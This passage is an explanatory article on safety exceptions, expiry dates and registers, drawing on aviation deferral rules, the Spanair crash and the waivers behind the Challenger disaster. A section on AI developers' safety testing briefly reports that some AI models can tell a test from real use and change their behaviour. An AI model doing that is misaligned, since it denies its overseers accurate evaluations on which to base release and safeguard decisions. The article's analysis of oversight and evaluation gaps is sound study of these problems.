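# Expiring waivers, exception registers and limits on deferred safety issues

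## What exceptions, expiry dates and registers are, and why open issues pile up

A safety exception is a recorded permission to operate while a safety requirement remains unmet. For example, an airline may fly an aircraft with a broken instrument, or a regulator may let a drug onto the market before the confirming trial has ended. Someone with authority grants the permission, usually on a promise that the missing repair, test or report will follow. Aviation, spaceflight, navies, information security and drug regulation all depend on such permissions, as do the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. A permission often outlasts the reason for it. Organisations try to prevent this with expiry dates, limits on extension, and a register, which is a central list of all open exceptions and findings, each with an owner and a date.

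### Why safety rules need exceptions

People write safety rules in advance and for the general case. Then equipment breaks far from a spare part, a test takes longer than scheduled, or an engineer discovers that a rule never fitted a particular machine. If an organisation allowed no exceptions, it would have to stop work over every small defect or, more likely, its staff would carry on and write nothing down. Unrecorded exceptions are worse than recorded ones because nobody can later find out how many requirements were unmet.

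Exceptions are unavoidable with experimental technology. The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent a decade studying the decisions behind the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In *Theorizing disaster* (2004), she describes finding a NASA document from before the first shuttle flight titled "The Acceptable Risk Process". In it, NASA acknowledged that some risk would remain after engineers had done everything possible for every component, so somebody had to decide before each launch whether the remaining risk was acceptable. The agency ranked the effects of failure for 60,000 parts, and more than 700 of them were in the same category as the solid rocket boosters that destroyed Challenger.

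A waiver is an exception that someone with authority over the requirement grants for a stated case. At NASA, it was a signed document issued after an extra review and an engineering risk assessment. The presidential commission on the Challenger accident took "waive" to mean "ignore". Vaughan considers this a misreading, because a waiver showed that people had followed the rules. A deferral is an exception that comes with a promise to complete the repair, test or report by a later date. An open finding is an unresolved safety problem that a test or review has turned up. It may not be covered by any exception, so a register needs to list findings as well as exceptions.

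### The parts of an exception system

Take a chemical plant whose rules require a working gas detector in every pump room. One detector fails, the replacement will take a week, and the manager wants to keep pumping. A complete exception would have five parts:

- The record holds the requirement, the room, the reason, the name of the person who approved the exception and the name of the person who must get the detector replaced.
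- The compensating measure is a temporary precaution that stands in for the unmet requirement. Here a worker walks through the room every hour with a handheld detector.
- The expiry date, ten days away, is the point at which the exception ends unless someone acts.
- The rule on extension settles who may move that date, how often and on what evidence. The plant might let a regional safety director do it once, on proof that the part is on order.
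- The consequence is what happens on day eleven with no new detector and no extension: the pumps stop.

With an expiry date, an exception ends unless somebody takes the trouble to renew it, instead of lasting until somebody takes the trouble to end it. The date has little value if renewal takes only a signature or if nothing happens when the date passes. The day limits on flying with broken equipment matter to airlines because the aircraft stays on the ground once the limit and any extension have run out.

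Compensating measures can work well enough that the repair loses its urgency. Whether this happens depends largely on who bears the burden of the measure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the AI model Claude Fable 5.1 explains that the company set its cybersecurity filters to a wider safety margin while it worked on making them more robust and less prone to false alarms. The filters therefore block some harmless requests. Paying customers notice this, which gives the company a commercial reason to finish the work. The worker who has to walk through the pump room every hour has much less say in when the repair gets done.

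An item leaves the register when a manager closes it, which means deciding that it needs no further tracking. The manager may close it because a new detector is in place, because the rule has changed, or because the risk now seems acceptable for good. A falling count of open items is therefore weak evidence that problems have been fixed.

### Normalization of deviance

Vaughan uses the term "normalization of deviance" for the way exceptions become permanent as a group comes to treat repeated departures from a standard as acceptable. The concept comes from the space shuttle, where hot gas repeatedly damaged the rubber O-rings that sealed the booster joints, although the design allowed no such damage. Vaughan reconstructed the decisions of 1977 to 1985 and found that engineers repeatedly saw the damage as a sign of danger, analysed it, and then redefined it as an acceptable risk. The first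 acceptance set a numerical standard, and once a mission had flown safely under it, that standard became the precedent for the next decision. Vaughan's chapter in NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2023) adds that the warnings were easy to discount. A flight with damage would be followed by one without, so a fix seemed to have worked. Later, damage became so frequent that the repetition looked like proof that the machine was running as predicted.

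The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, compared this to Russian roulette, saying NASA flew again because it had got away with it the last time. Vaughan disagrees, arguing that managers and engineers reached these decisions together, followed the rules, and believed their analysis showed it was safe to fly. The dispute affects the choice of remedy, because discipline might restrain reckless managers but does little to stop conscientious people whose procedures lead them gradually to unsafe decisions. To prevent that, an organisation has to change the procedure. An expiry date is one such change, because someone must argue the case again. Even then, reviewers have to judge the item against the original requirement. If they compare it with the last extension, each renewal moves further from that requirement.

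Safe outcomes are evidence that a flaw is tolerable, but weaker evidence than they seem. If a flaw has a 5% chance of causing disaster on each flight, there is still about a 60% chance that ten flights in a row will be safe (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60).

### The arithmetic of accumulation

Open items pile up even where nobody's judgement drifts. The relevant theorem comes from queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines. Little (2011), in *Little’s Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary*, gives it as

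L = λW

where L is the average number of items in a system, λ the average rate at which they arrive, and W the average time that each one stays. Suppose an organisation makes 12 releases a year and each release leaves 4 open items. Then λ is 48 a year. If the average item stays open for six months, W is 0.5 years and L is 24. Now let the organisation set a limit of 90 days and really enforce it. W cannot exceed 90/365, or about a quarter of a year, and so the average stock cannot exceed about 12.

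If N items arrive over a period of length T, and the register starts and ends empty, the graph of open items against time has an area A beneath it, measured in item-days. The average stock is A/T and the arrival rate is N/T. The average stay is A/N, because each item adds one item-day to the area for every day it is open. Multiplying N/T by A/N gives A/T, so the average stock equals the arrival rate times the average stay. Little explains this in physical terms by noting that an item counted in the queue is also accumulating waiting time at that moment. The result does not require steady arrivals or a particular order of service, and a version of it holds for a register that is never empty. If the arrival rate is fixed, the only way to reduce the average stock is to shorten the average stay.

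The law also holds for each class of item separately, which is useful because an average can hide large differences between classes. Suppose 36 of the 48 yearly items are easy and stay open for two months, while the other 12 are hard and stay open for eighteen. The easy items contribute 6 to the average stock and the hard ones 18. The total is still 24 and the average life still six months, but the hard items, a quarter of those opened each year, make up three quarters of the stock. A 90-day limit would not affect the easy items but would cut the number of hard ones in the stock from 18 to about 3.

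W has to include the items that are still open. A manager who averages only over closed items can miss the problem. If half of each year's 48 items close within a month and the rest never close, the average life of a closed item is under a month, but the number of open items grows by 24 a year.

Little describes the law as a tool for measurement, not forecasting, and applying it does not add staff to do the repairs. If 48 items arrive each year and the staff can resolve only 40, eight a year will miss the deadline, however long it is. The organisation must then extend them, close them without fixing them or make fewer releases. Of the five parts, only a consequence that halts releases also reduces the arrival rate. Speeding up releases makes the problem worse because more items arrive and the same staff have less time for each. A manager on the shuttle's booster project, looking back on the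 rising launch rate before Challenger, told Vaughan, "We were just getting buried under all this stuff."

### Why items judged one at a time mislead

Reviewers usually consider open items one at a time, and each may look tolerable. Suppose each open item has a 0.5% chance of causing serious harm over the next six months. That 1 in 200 chance may seem acceptable if it allows an on-time release. If the items are independent, the chance that at least one of n items causes harm is 1 − (1 − 0.005)ⁿ, which is about 11% for 24 items. The table applies this formula to several combinations of release pace and how long items stay open on average, assuming 4 open items per release.

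| Releases a year | Average life of an item | Average open items | Chance of serious harm in six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 90 days | 12 | 6% |
| 12 | six months | 24 | 11% |
| 12 | one year | 48 | 21% |
| 24 | six months | 48 | 21% |

The assumption that items are independent can fail. For example, several items may share a trigger, so that one rare event sets them off together. This may lower the chance of harm and cannot raise it above the sum of the individual chances, 24 × 0.5% = 12%, but the harm would be larger when it came.

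Interaction between exceptions is more serious because it changes the 0.5% itself. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone attempts a dangerous misuse of a system in the next six months, and two filters each stop 95% of attempts. With one filter out of service, the chance of harm is 10% × 5%, or 0.5%. A reviewer who considers either outage alone, assuming that the other filter works, will get that figure and may well approve the exception. With both filters out, the chance is 10%, twenty times as high. Only someone who sees both exceptions together can catch this, which is a large part of the case for a single register. Vaughan's chapter for NASA draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis for the general point that a disturbance in one part of a densely connected system has effects elsewhere that nobody can fully anticipate.

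Having many open issues also makes a serious one harder to notice. Shuttle missions regularly came back with anomalies on many parts, so the O-ring damage did not stand out as the danger signal it seems in retrospect.

### What AI developers test, and how gaps arise

At a frontier AI developer, a company whose models are at or near the limit of current capability, many of the open items concern tests. Before a release, the developer tests what the model could help a malicious user do and how it behaves when it acts with some independence. Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5.1, covered seven areas, including cyberattack skills, resistance to hidden instructions in web pages and documents, and signs of deception or other misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour the developer doesn't intend.

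The developer reports the results in a system card, also called a model card, which describes one model's safety tests and safeguards. Anthropic publishes one with each model release, and the card for Fable 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages. The tests and safeguards follow a safety framework, the developer's published rules on which capabilities it tests for and which safeguards they trigger. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, includes a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons of a known kind. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached this threshold, so it applies real-time filters, access controls and security against theft of the model. The company also issues risk reports, on a separate schedule, that cover all its models together.

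An evaluation gap is a safety test that was due but the developer did not run, ran weakly or ran on a different version of the model. There can be good reasons for a gap. For several of the weapons tests, Anthropic used an earlier snapshot of Mythos 5.1 (a version saved during training) without the usual safety training, because a model that refuses to answer looks less capable than it is. Anthropic calls that snapshot representative. However, a summary a few pages earlier in the card describes all these evaluations as run on the final snapshot, so someone who read only the summary would not know about the earlier one.

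Cost is another reason. Anthropic may omit uplift trials, experiments on how far a model improves people's performance at a dangerous task, for models that do not push the frontier, because the result would be unlikely to change its assessment. Tests can also stop being informative. In a simulated influence campaign, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the campaign's targets were simulated people and the test appeared saturated, meaning that models score too near the top for it to tell them apart. Some gaps arise without anyone choosing them. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) warns that some models can now distinguish a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly.

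The twelve releases a year in the worked example are close to a real pace, since Anthropic made five releases in five months of 2026. It published a separate *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, Claude Sonnet 5 on 30 June and Claude Opus 5 on 24 July. Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September, and the company announced the next version on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

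At such a pace, a developer relies on comparing new models with its earlier ones. In July Anthropic reasoned that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5, which it had already judged to pose very low alignment risk, and that Opus 5 showed no new concerning alignment properties. This saves work and is often sound. But a gap in the older assessment then carries over unnoticed to the new model unless someone has recorded it separately, much as each shuttle flight inherited the standard of the one before. The baseline can also become more cautious. In September Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations.

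## Flying with broken equipment: the minimum equipment list

An airliner may fly several times a day, so a fault on one flight carries over to the next unless someone fixes it in between. Airlines often defer repairs, but they may do so only for equipment on their minimum equipment list, which sets out what may be out of order at takeoff, on what conditions and for how long. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) *Development and Use of an Operator’s MEL, NEF Program, and CDL* (2023) explains how to write and use a list. This guidance does not have the force of law, but the FAA must approve each airline's list and authorise its use, and the repair deadlines are part of that authorisation.

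### From a fault to a departure

By default, the law requires everything on board to work. An aircraft is airworthy only if it matches its approved design and is in a condition for safe operation, and an aircraft with even one broken instrument no longer matches its design. The minimum equipment list counts as an approved change to the design, so it relaxes the rule for the items on it. Any other item that affects airworthiness must work. The list therefore doesn't need to state that an aircraft must have its engines and rudder, and if an airline leaves an item off by mistake, the aircraft can't fly with that item broken.

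Specialists judge the safety of each exception long before the fault occurs. For every type of aircraft, an FAA board develops a master list from the manufacturer's proposal. The airline then writes its own list, which may be stricter but not more lenient. Anyone who proposes a new entry has to explain, among other things, what would take over the item's function, how much work its loss would add for the crew, and what the next most critical failure would be. A mechanic at the gate, with passengers waiting, therefore has to find the entry and meet its conditions, but doesn't have to work out whether the aircraft can safely fly without the item.

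Suppose that a crew preparing for departure finds that the distance-measuring equipment, a radio aid to navigation, has failed. The process would run as follows:

1. The crew records the fault in the aircraft's logbook. The date of this entry determines the deadline.
2. A mechanic either repairs the equipment or looks it up in the list. If it has no entry, the aircraft stays where it is.
3. The mechanic reads the conditions. For this equipment, the FAA gives the example of a rule that the flight must remain below about 24,000 feet. Other entries require a maintenance task, such as locking a valve shut, or a change in how the crew operates the aircraft.
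4. The mechanic completes any such task and puts a label, known as a placard, in the cockpit so that nobody relies on the equipment.
5. The dispatcher, who plans the flight from the ground, chooses a route and altitude that meet the conditions and notes the deferral on the flight's release.
6. The captain accepts the aircraft and flies it within the conditions.
7. Mechanics repair the equipment before the deadline and record the repair.

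The list applies until the pilot adds power for takeoff. If a fault appears while the aircraft is taxiing, the crew cannot take off until someone has repaired or deferred it. If it appears in the air, the crew follows the flight manual, and someone must repair or defer the fault before the next takeoff.

If the dispatcher in the example broke a condition by planning a flight at 30,000 feet, or if the mechanics missed the deadline, the permission would lapse without any official having to decide on a penalty. The aircraft would no longer be airworthy, and flying it would break federal rules. The airline also bears much of the cost while a deferral lasts, because restrictions on altitude, weight or weather can make flights more expensive or rule them out. This gives it a reason to finish the repair early that the manager of the pump room did not have.

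### Repair categories and extensions

Each entry belongs to one of four categories, which set how long the item may remain out of order. The count excludes the day of discovery, which is the day someone recorded the fault. The table shows the deadlines for a fault recorded at 10 a.m. on 26 January.

| Category | Time allowed | Deadline | Latest deadline if the airline extends it |
|---|---|---|---|
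| A | Stated in the entry | Depends on the entry | The airline may not extend it |
| B | 3 days | Midnight at the end of 29 January | Midnight at the end of 1 February |
| C | 10 days | Midnight at the end of 5 February | Midnight at the end of 15 February |
| D | 120 days | Midnight at the end of 26 May (25 May in a leap year) | The airline may not extend it |

The count starts at the next midnight, so the airline in this example has ten days and fourteen hours to make a category C repair. If the crew had recorded the fault at 11 p.m., the airline would have had ten days and one hour.

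Category A is the most flexible. An entry can set the limit in flights, flying hours or "flight days", which are calendar days on which the aircraft begins at least one flight. An aircraft parked for a week uses up no flight days, so the limit depends on exposure to the risk. The same idea matters for AI models that developers replace every few weeks. When the limit is in flights or hours, the count begins as soon as the airline defers the item, so use on the first day counts.

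An airline may extend a category B or C deadline once on its own authority. It should notify the FAA within 24 hours, and the extension may not be longer than the original interval. A category C item can therefore stay open for at most twenty days, plus the rest of the day the fault was found, before the airline must ask the FAA for more time. Any extension for category A or D needs the FAA's agreement. If the FAA sees evident abuse, it may take away an airline's right to extend deadlines itself.

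These rules make each further delay harder to obtain. The airline can decide on the first delay itself and then notify the FAA, but the second requires the consent of an outsider who gains nothing from keeping the aircraft in service. Because the notice comes after the decision, it restrains an airline only if someone at the FAA reads the notices and spots a pattern.

### Several faults on one aircraft

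An airline must also run a programme to manage its deferrals. A supervisor should review how many items are open on each aircraft and, for each item, the reason for any delay, the length of the delay and the estimated repair date. The programme must assign responsibility for the work to named jobs and include a plan for parts, staff and facilities. This ties the deadlines to the airline's capacity to do repairs.

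The guidance covers combinations of faults in much less detail. In a short passage, the FAA warns that a broken component in one system can affect another system, or limit whether the airline may defer a fault there. The FAA says staff should be aware of this and consider what else might fail during the flight. The passage contains no maximum number of open items and no method for assessing a combination. The airline's staff have to notice if two deferrals remove each other's backup, as with the pair of filters described earlier.

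Some entries account for a known connection between systems. For example, an airline could defer a fault in one aircraft type's parking-brake indicator only if the takeoff warning system was working. Another entry for the same type had no such condition, an omission that became important after a crash at Madrid.

### Spanair flight 5022

On 20 August 2008, a Spanair MD-82 crashed while taking off from Madrid, killing 154 of the 172 people on board. About half an hour earlier, mechanics had deferred a fault under the minimum equipment list, according to *Report A-032/2008* from Spain's accident investigation commission (CIAIAC).

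European rules at the time closely resembled the American ones. Spanish law also had four repair categories, and category C allowed ten days, not counting the day of discovery. The captain could refuse an aircraft even when the list permitted the flight. The Spanish authority's approval of Spanair's list expressly excluded the text of the accompanying maintenance and operating procedures, whereas the FAA reviews such procedures. European rules did not require mechanics to find the cause of a fault before deferring it, and the European regulator saw no safety benefit in requiring this, provided that people used the list correctly.

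The fault concerned the outside air temperature probe, which had a heater to keep ice off that was supposed to run only in flight. As the aircraft taxied out, the reading climbed to 104 °C, a sign that the heater was running on the ground, and the crew turned back. Spanair had another aircraft available and authorised a swap, but the crew decided to wait for the mechanics' assessment. The mechanics found an entry that allowed flights with the heater out of order if no icing was forecast. The day was clear and about 28 °C. They pulled a circuit breaker to cut the heater's power, labelled the temperature display and recorded a category C deferral.

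The pilots then failed to extend the flaps and slats, the movable parts of the wing that provide extra lift at low speed, and did not catch the mistake during their checks. The takeoff warning system should have sounded an alarm but did not.

The heater and the alarm both depended on an electrical relay, R2-5, which switched them according to whether the aircraft was on the ground or in the air. If the whole relay stuck in its "air" position, the heater would come on and the alarm would be disabled. An overheated probe could therefore be a sign that the alarm was not working. Spanair's list did not include the alarm, so the aircraft could not legally depart without it, but the heater entry did not require mechanics to test the alarm. The mechanic who had consulted the list told investigators that he had not suspected any connection.

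CIAIAC never established why the alarm failed, but there was good reason to suspect the R2-5 relay. Boeing, which had taken over responsibility for the aircraft type, had received 90 relevant reports of probes overheating on the ground between 2000 and 2008, and in 72 of them the cause was R2-5. Boeing also knew of six cases in which the probe overheated and the alarm failed its test. Mechanics fixed four of them by replacing the relay. When investigators disconnected the relay's power in a ground test on a similar aircraft, the alarm stopped working, and the only abnormal reading in the cockpit was a hot probe.

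The relay from the wreckage did not fully fit this explanation. Two contacts in the heater's section had fused and later separated, which could account for the overheating. But when investigators clamped contacts together in one section, the other sections, including the one for the alarm, still worked normally. Evidence from the engines and the stall warning system suggested that the relay had power and that its coil was sound. Fire had destroyed much of the wiring, so the investigators could not check every other possible cause. The deferred fault may have been a symptom of the fatal one, or the two may have been unrelated.

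The deferral also disabled the autothrottle for takeoff, because the circuit breaker that fed the heater also fed a panel that the autothrottle needed. The list had a separate entry for autothrottle faults, but the mechanics recorded only the one for the heater. The first officer brought up the autothrottle several times before takeoff, and its loss helped to distract the crew from a third system. CIAIAC concluded that worry about the autothrottle took up much of the first officer's attention and that the delay had put the captain in a hurry.

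### A deadline that had not started

The deferral at Madrid was too new for the ten-day limit to matter. The flight recorder showed six episodes of overheating in three days, all before takeoff, and the crews recorded three of them in the logbook. Mechanics investigated twice, on 19 August in Madrid and overnight in Barcelona, but the heater worked normally each time and they returned the aircraft to service. Because they did not defer the fault on either occasion, no repair period began.

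Spanair's computer system issued a notice when the same fault code appeared three times on one aircraft within seven days. The third logbook entry came on the day of the crash. If the crews had recorded every episode and staff had given them all the same code, the third entry would have come a day earlier, on 19 August. A deadline on deferrals offers little protection against an intermittent fault that mechanics keep closing because they cannot reproduce it. To catch such a fault, the register has to link each new entry to the earlier closed ones.

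Another Spanair aircraft had the same symptom in May 2008. Mechanics first reset a breaker and returned the aircraft to service. When the heater came on again the next day, they pulled the breaker and deferred the fault under both entries. The operations office then took the aircraft off the schedule to avoid delays, which gave the mechanics more time. They replaced the relay, and the fault disappeared. Mechanics used the list in much the same way in both cases, but this aircraft was not about to leave with passengers.

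A simple test of the alarm might have prevented the Madrid crash. After a similar crash in Detroit in 1987, the manufacturer recommended testing the alarm before every flight. Twenty-one years later, Spanair was still testing it only before the first flight of the day, and none of the six episodes occurred before a first flight. The recommendation had no deadline and no legal force, so an airline didn't need an exception to disregard it. Two months after the Madrid crash, the European regulator made the test compulsory. The FAA then issued an alert that only recommended it.

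According to GCS Safety's *Safety Sense* (2020), the investigators also recommended adding a test of the alarm to the heater's entry in the master list, and asked the European regulator to clarify whether mechanics must find the source of a fault before using a list. The alarm test would be easy to add but would cover only a connection that somebody already knows about. A general duty to diagnose would catch more problems but would also ground many aircraft for faults that turn out to be harmless. A middle course would be to require a diagnosis when a fault returns after mechanics have closed it, which would have applied to the Spanair aircraft.

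Even a clear prohibition depends on the people at the airport to apply it. In July 2009, the crew of another Spanair aircraft saw an overheated probe, remembered the accident and tested the alarm, which failed. The pilots checked that the flaps and slats were in the right position, recorded the fault and flew to Barcelona, although the list did not allow departure without a working alarm.

### What audits have found

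Audits by the inspector general of the US Department of Transportation, who examines the FAA's work, give a broader view than a single crash of how often airlines stretch or break the limits. AVweb's *DOT Watchdog Faults FAA Oversight Of SkyWest Maintenance Practices* reports that auditors found improper deferrals of listed items at the regional airline SkyWest, as well as flights that left without required inspections. SkyWest had also given pilots maintenance tasks that its approved procedures did not allow them to do. The FAA had been working on 32 problems at the airline since 2021 and had dealt with 26 by the time of the audit, yet violations continued. The auditors recommended, among other things, that the FAA stop its inspectors from sending ordinary letters when they should send formal compliance letters.

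That is direct evidence of misuse, but it doesn't show how common misuse is. Even a good count of deferrals can leave the reasons for them unclear. At American Airlines, the average number of open deferrals rose by 32%, from 298 to 394, between 2004 and the first five months of 2008. FAA inspectors tracked the total but did not identify which kinds of parts were involved or what was causing the deferrals.

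By Little's law, such a rise can come from more new deferrals or from longer ones. Suppose the average deferral lasted ten days in 2004, which would mean about 30 new ones a day. By 2008, the airline could have been opening 39 a day and still taking ten days over each, or opening 30 a day and taking thirteen. More faults or more aircraft would explain the first case, while the second would mean that repairs were slowing down. An inspector who also had the opening and closing dates could quickly tell which had happened.

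The limits also depend on inspectors having time to check. Fortune (2026) reported in February on an audit of the FAA's oversight of United Airlines, which found too few inspectors and high staff turnover. In some cases inspectors had improperly done reviews by video or other remote means instead of going to see the work. An agency in that position will struggle to notice an airline abusing its right to extend deadlines, however clear the rule against it.

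More inspections do not necessarily solve this. The Spanish authority had inspected Spanair's operations 352 times in 2008 before the crash. CIAIAC reviewed six months of the aircraft's logbook and found that about 76% of the entries, excluding routine daily and pre-flight checks, did not cite the maintenance instructions the mechanics had used. Spanair's internal quality audits from 2005 to 2008 had missed the problem.

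It is unclear how reliably the limits keep aircraft with overdue repairs on the ground. The audits show improper deferrals and weak supervision, but they do not measure how often aircraft fly with overdue repairs or estimate how many accidents the limits prevent. The most useful figures would be the share of deferrals that airlines extend, the share that run past their deadline, and the number of faults that return soon after a deferral is closed. Airlines should already have most of this information, since they have to track when they defer and repair each item and tell the FAA when they extend a deadline.

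## The launch constraint waived before Challenger

In July 1985, after hot gas got past a seal in one of the space shuttle's boosters, NASA imposed a launch constraint, a formal block on launches and a stronger device than the airlines' minimum equipment list. A manager then lifted the constraint for each of the next six flights. The seventh flight was Challenger's last, on 28 January 1986, and nobody recorded lifting the constraint for it. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) details this history and includes sworn testimony from the managers and engineers involved.

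### A seal that never seated

Each booster was a stack of steel segments filled with solid fuel. Field joints connected the segments, and a nozzle joint connected the casing to the nozzle. Each joint had a primary O-ring, a secondary O-ring behind it as a backup, and a layer of putty to shield the rings from hot gas. Morton Thiokol built the rocket motors in Utah, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama managed the work.

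Flight 51-B took off on 29 April 1985. Thiokol took apart the flight's left nozzle joint eight weeks later, after another shuttle had flown. The inspection on 25 June showed that the primary O-ring had never sealed. Gas had eroded 0.171 inches of it and 0.032 inches of the secondary ring, which had held. In February, engineers had projected maximum erosion of 0.070 inches for the primary ring and 0.004 inches for the secondary.

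Marshall recorded faults from flights, tests and returned hardware in a central Problem Assessment System. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, put a launch constraint on the nozzle-joint problem. The constraint appears in the system from 10 July and applied to flight 51-F, later that month, and the flights after it.

### What a launch constraint required

NASA ranked shuttle parts by the consequence of failure. Criticality 1 meant loss of life or of the vehicle, Criticality 2 meant loss of the mission, and an added R marked parts that had a backup. In September 1980 Robert Lindstrom, who ran Marshall's shuttle projects office, issued guidelines on open problems with parts in these categories. Each problem would be a launch constraint until engineers had either established a way to stop it recurring or shown that it "will not occur" on the coming flight, for instance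 because the vehicle had a different configuration.

Mulloy testified to a much weaker requirement, that a constraint obliged the project to present its data at the flight readiness review, the series of meetings that cleared each shuttle for launch. The data had to show whether the latest damage was within past experience and whether the earlier reasons for flying still held. William Rogers, who chaired the commission, asked whether "address it" meant "think about it". Mulloy said no, it meant presenting the data.

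Lindstrom's guidelines said the managers had to ask whether the fault would happen again, but under Mulloy's reading they could also ask whether the shuttle would survive if it did. The reasons in the tracker for letting 51-F fly mostly concerned survival. O-rings had sealed in tests after losing 0.125 inches, and a new model predicted that the secondary ring would lose at most 0.075 inches. Thiokol had extended the model because the old one assumed that the primary ring would seal.

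The managers had one argument that the failure would not recur. Before a flight, technicians tested the primary ring by forcing gas into the space between the two rings. For 51-B they had used 100 pounds per square inch, and engineers concluded that the putty had held back this pressure and hidden a faulty ring. At 200 pounds, the gas would blow through the putty and reveal the leak.

The test used as a compensating measure left holes in the putty, which gave hot gas a path to the O-ring during launch. According to the Rogers Commission, nozzle joints showed damage on 12% of flights when the test pressure was 50 pounds, 56% at 100 pounds and 88% at 200 pounds. Mulloy accepted that the test could make holes but not that pressure alone explained the trend, since the putty had changed and NASA was reusing more of the casings. There were only about eight flights at each pressure, too few to determine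 how much each change contributed. The test managers relied on made a complete failure to seal less likely, but it probably made lesser damage more common.

Mulloy waived the constraint for all six flights below. A nozzle joint showed signs of heat or damage after five of them.

| Flight | Launch | Nozzle joints | Field joints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51-F | 29 July 1985 | Signs of heat on one primary ring | No damage |
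| 51-I | 27 August 1985 | One primary ring eroded in two places | No damage |
| 51-J | 3 October 1985 | No damage | No damage |
| 61-A | 30 October 1985 | One primary ring eroded | Gas past two primary rings |
| 61-B | 26 November 1985 | Two primary rings eroded, gas past one of them | No damage |
| 61-C | 12 January 1986 | One primary ring eroded, gas past another | One primary ring eroded |

### Who could lift it, and who knew

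Rogers summed up the arrangement to Mulloy as "you put it on and you take it off", and Mulloy agreed. Lawrence Wear, who managed the rocket motor under Mulloy, provided the reasons for each waiver. Marshall's quality staff checked that the problem had come up at the review, and Wear's office initialled the tracker. The head of the quality staff reported to Marshall's director of science and engineering, who also oversaw the development of the shuttle hardware. Marshall, the centre responsible for the boosters, could therefore make the decision on its own.

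After severe erosion of a nozzle on the eighth shuttle flight, some staff wanted to launch the ninth with the nozzles already fitted, but Mulloy refused. NASA rolled the shuttle back from the pad and replaced the part, which delayed the launch by about two months. A better nozzle was available then, but there was no equivalent for the O-ring joints. In August 1985, Thiokol was still sorting through 43 possible designs for the field joint and 20 for the nozzle joint, and one of its engineers expected some of the long-term solutions to take several years. Refusing a waiver for the O-rings would have meant stopping shuttle flights with no date for resuming them.

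The shuttle programme office at Johnson Space Center in Houston and NASA headquarters in Washington were both above Marshall. A written rule required Marshall to tell the programme office about any launch constraint. Yet the Rogers Commission found that neither Arnold Aldrich, who ran that office, nor Jesse Moore, the head of space flight at headquarters, knew of the constraint or the six waivers when they reviewed Challenger's readiness.

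They had known something about the joint's problems. Moore testified that he heard in July about the erosion on 51-B and the higher test pressure. On 19 August, Thiokol and Marshall briefed headquarters on the whole record of O-ring damage, and the Rogers Commission considered that briefing detailed enough to require corrective action before the next flight. Senior officials heard about a fault with a remedy, but Marshall had not told them that the fault was formally a constraint on launches or that a project manager was waiving the constraint flight by flight.

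Mulloy insisted that everyone had known of the concern, but conceded that he had never explicitly said at the higher-level reviews that he was waiving a constraint. The commission found no mention of one in any readiness briefing. Its absence from the headquarters review for 51-F proves little, because that meeting took place on 2 July, eight days before the constraint's date in the tracker. The timing does not explain its absence from the briefings for later flights.

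Routine reports would not have filled the gap. Until 1983, Marshall had to report all problems with flight-critical hardware to the programme office. That year NASA limited the requirement to problems with shared hardware or the connections between major parts. The safety director at Johnson, who had proposed the change, later said it was meant to streamline reporting once the shuttle was in regular operation. The Rogers Commission checked Marshall's monthly lists of open problems for 1984 and 1985 and found that none had gone to the programme's management. One copy went to an engineer in flight control, and a safety contractor at Johnson received statistics without descriptions of the problems.

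Information also lost detail as it moved up through the readiness reviews. In February 1985, an 18-page analysis of O-ring damage had been cut to a single chart by the time it reached headquarters. Mulloy said this was because the top-level review usually had four hours for the entire shuttle.

### The joint without a constraint

Challenger broke apart because a field joint failed in its right booster. The constraint applied to the nozzle joint.

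The field joint was the more dangerous of the two. In December 1982 Marshall had reclassified it from Criticality 1R to Criticality 1, because pressure inside the motor could bend the joint open until the secondary ring no longer touched the metal. NASA had put a constraint only on the nozzle joint, which kept its 1R rating because its secondary ring was still recognised as a backup.

From February 1984, the tracker had a separate entry for field joint erosion, with the launch constraint listed as "none". The following month, staff wrote in the entry that some erosion might occur on future flights. They said that it could reach at most 0.090 inches and that a ring with 0.095 inches missing had sealed in a test, so it was "not a constraint to future launches". Lindstrom's guidelines required grounds for believing that a problem would not occur. The staff accepted that erosion might occur,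 but argued that the ring would still seal to avoid imposing a constraint in the first place.

After 51-B, that argument was much weaker. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, told Mulloy that if the analysis of the nozzle joint had proved wrong, the similar analysis of the field joint should at least have been suspect. Mulloy replied that the low test pressure had caused the nozzle failure, and that technicians were already testing field joints at 200 pounds. But Roger Boisjoly, a seal specialist at Thiokol, had warned in a memo of 31 July 1985 that the same thing could happen in a field joint and could result in the loss of a crew.

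The field joint was flying under a waiver instead. The shuttle's requirements called for such systems to survive one failure, and after the reclassification the joint did not meet them. Headquarters approved the waiver on 28 March 1983, a week before the next launch. Michael Weeks, who signed it, recalled thinking of the booster as "one of the least worrisome things we had in the program". NASA was still relying on the waiver almost three years later. Unlike the constraint, it did not require anyone to justify flying again before each launch.

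### How the problem was closed

During the December 1985 telephone meeting on open problems, Marshall staff asked Thiokol to shorten the list by closing problems, especially those open for six months or more. Brian Russell, a Thiokol manager, understood that the request came from James Kingsbury, Marshall's director of science and engineering. Kingsbury was still concerned about the joint and had written to Mulloy in September that the O-rings needed priority attention.

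On 6 December, Russell wrote a memo with 17 reasons for closing the O-ring problems, among them tests that Thiokol had not yet done. When Rogers later asked why he would close a problem that he was still trying to solve, Russell answered, "Because I was asked to do it." On 10 December, Allan McDonald, who directed the motor project at Thiokol, sent Wear a formal request to close the problems, although he wrote that they "will not be resolved for some time".

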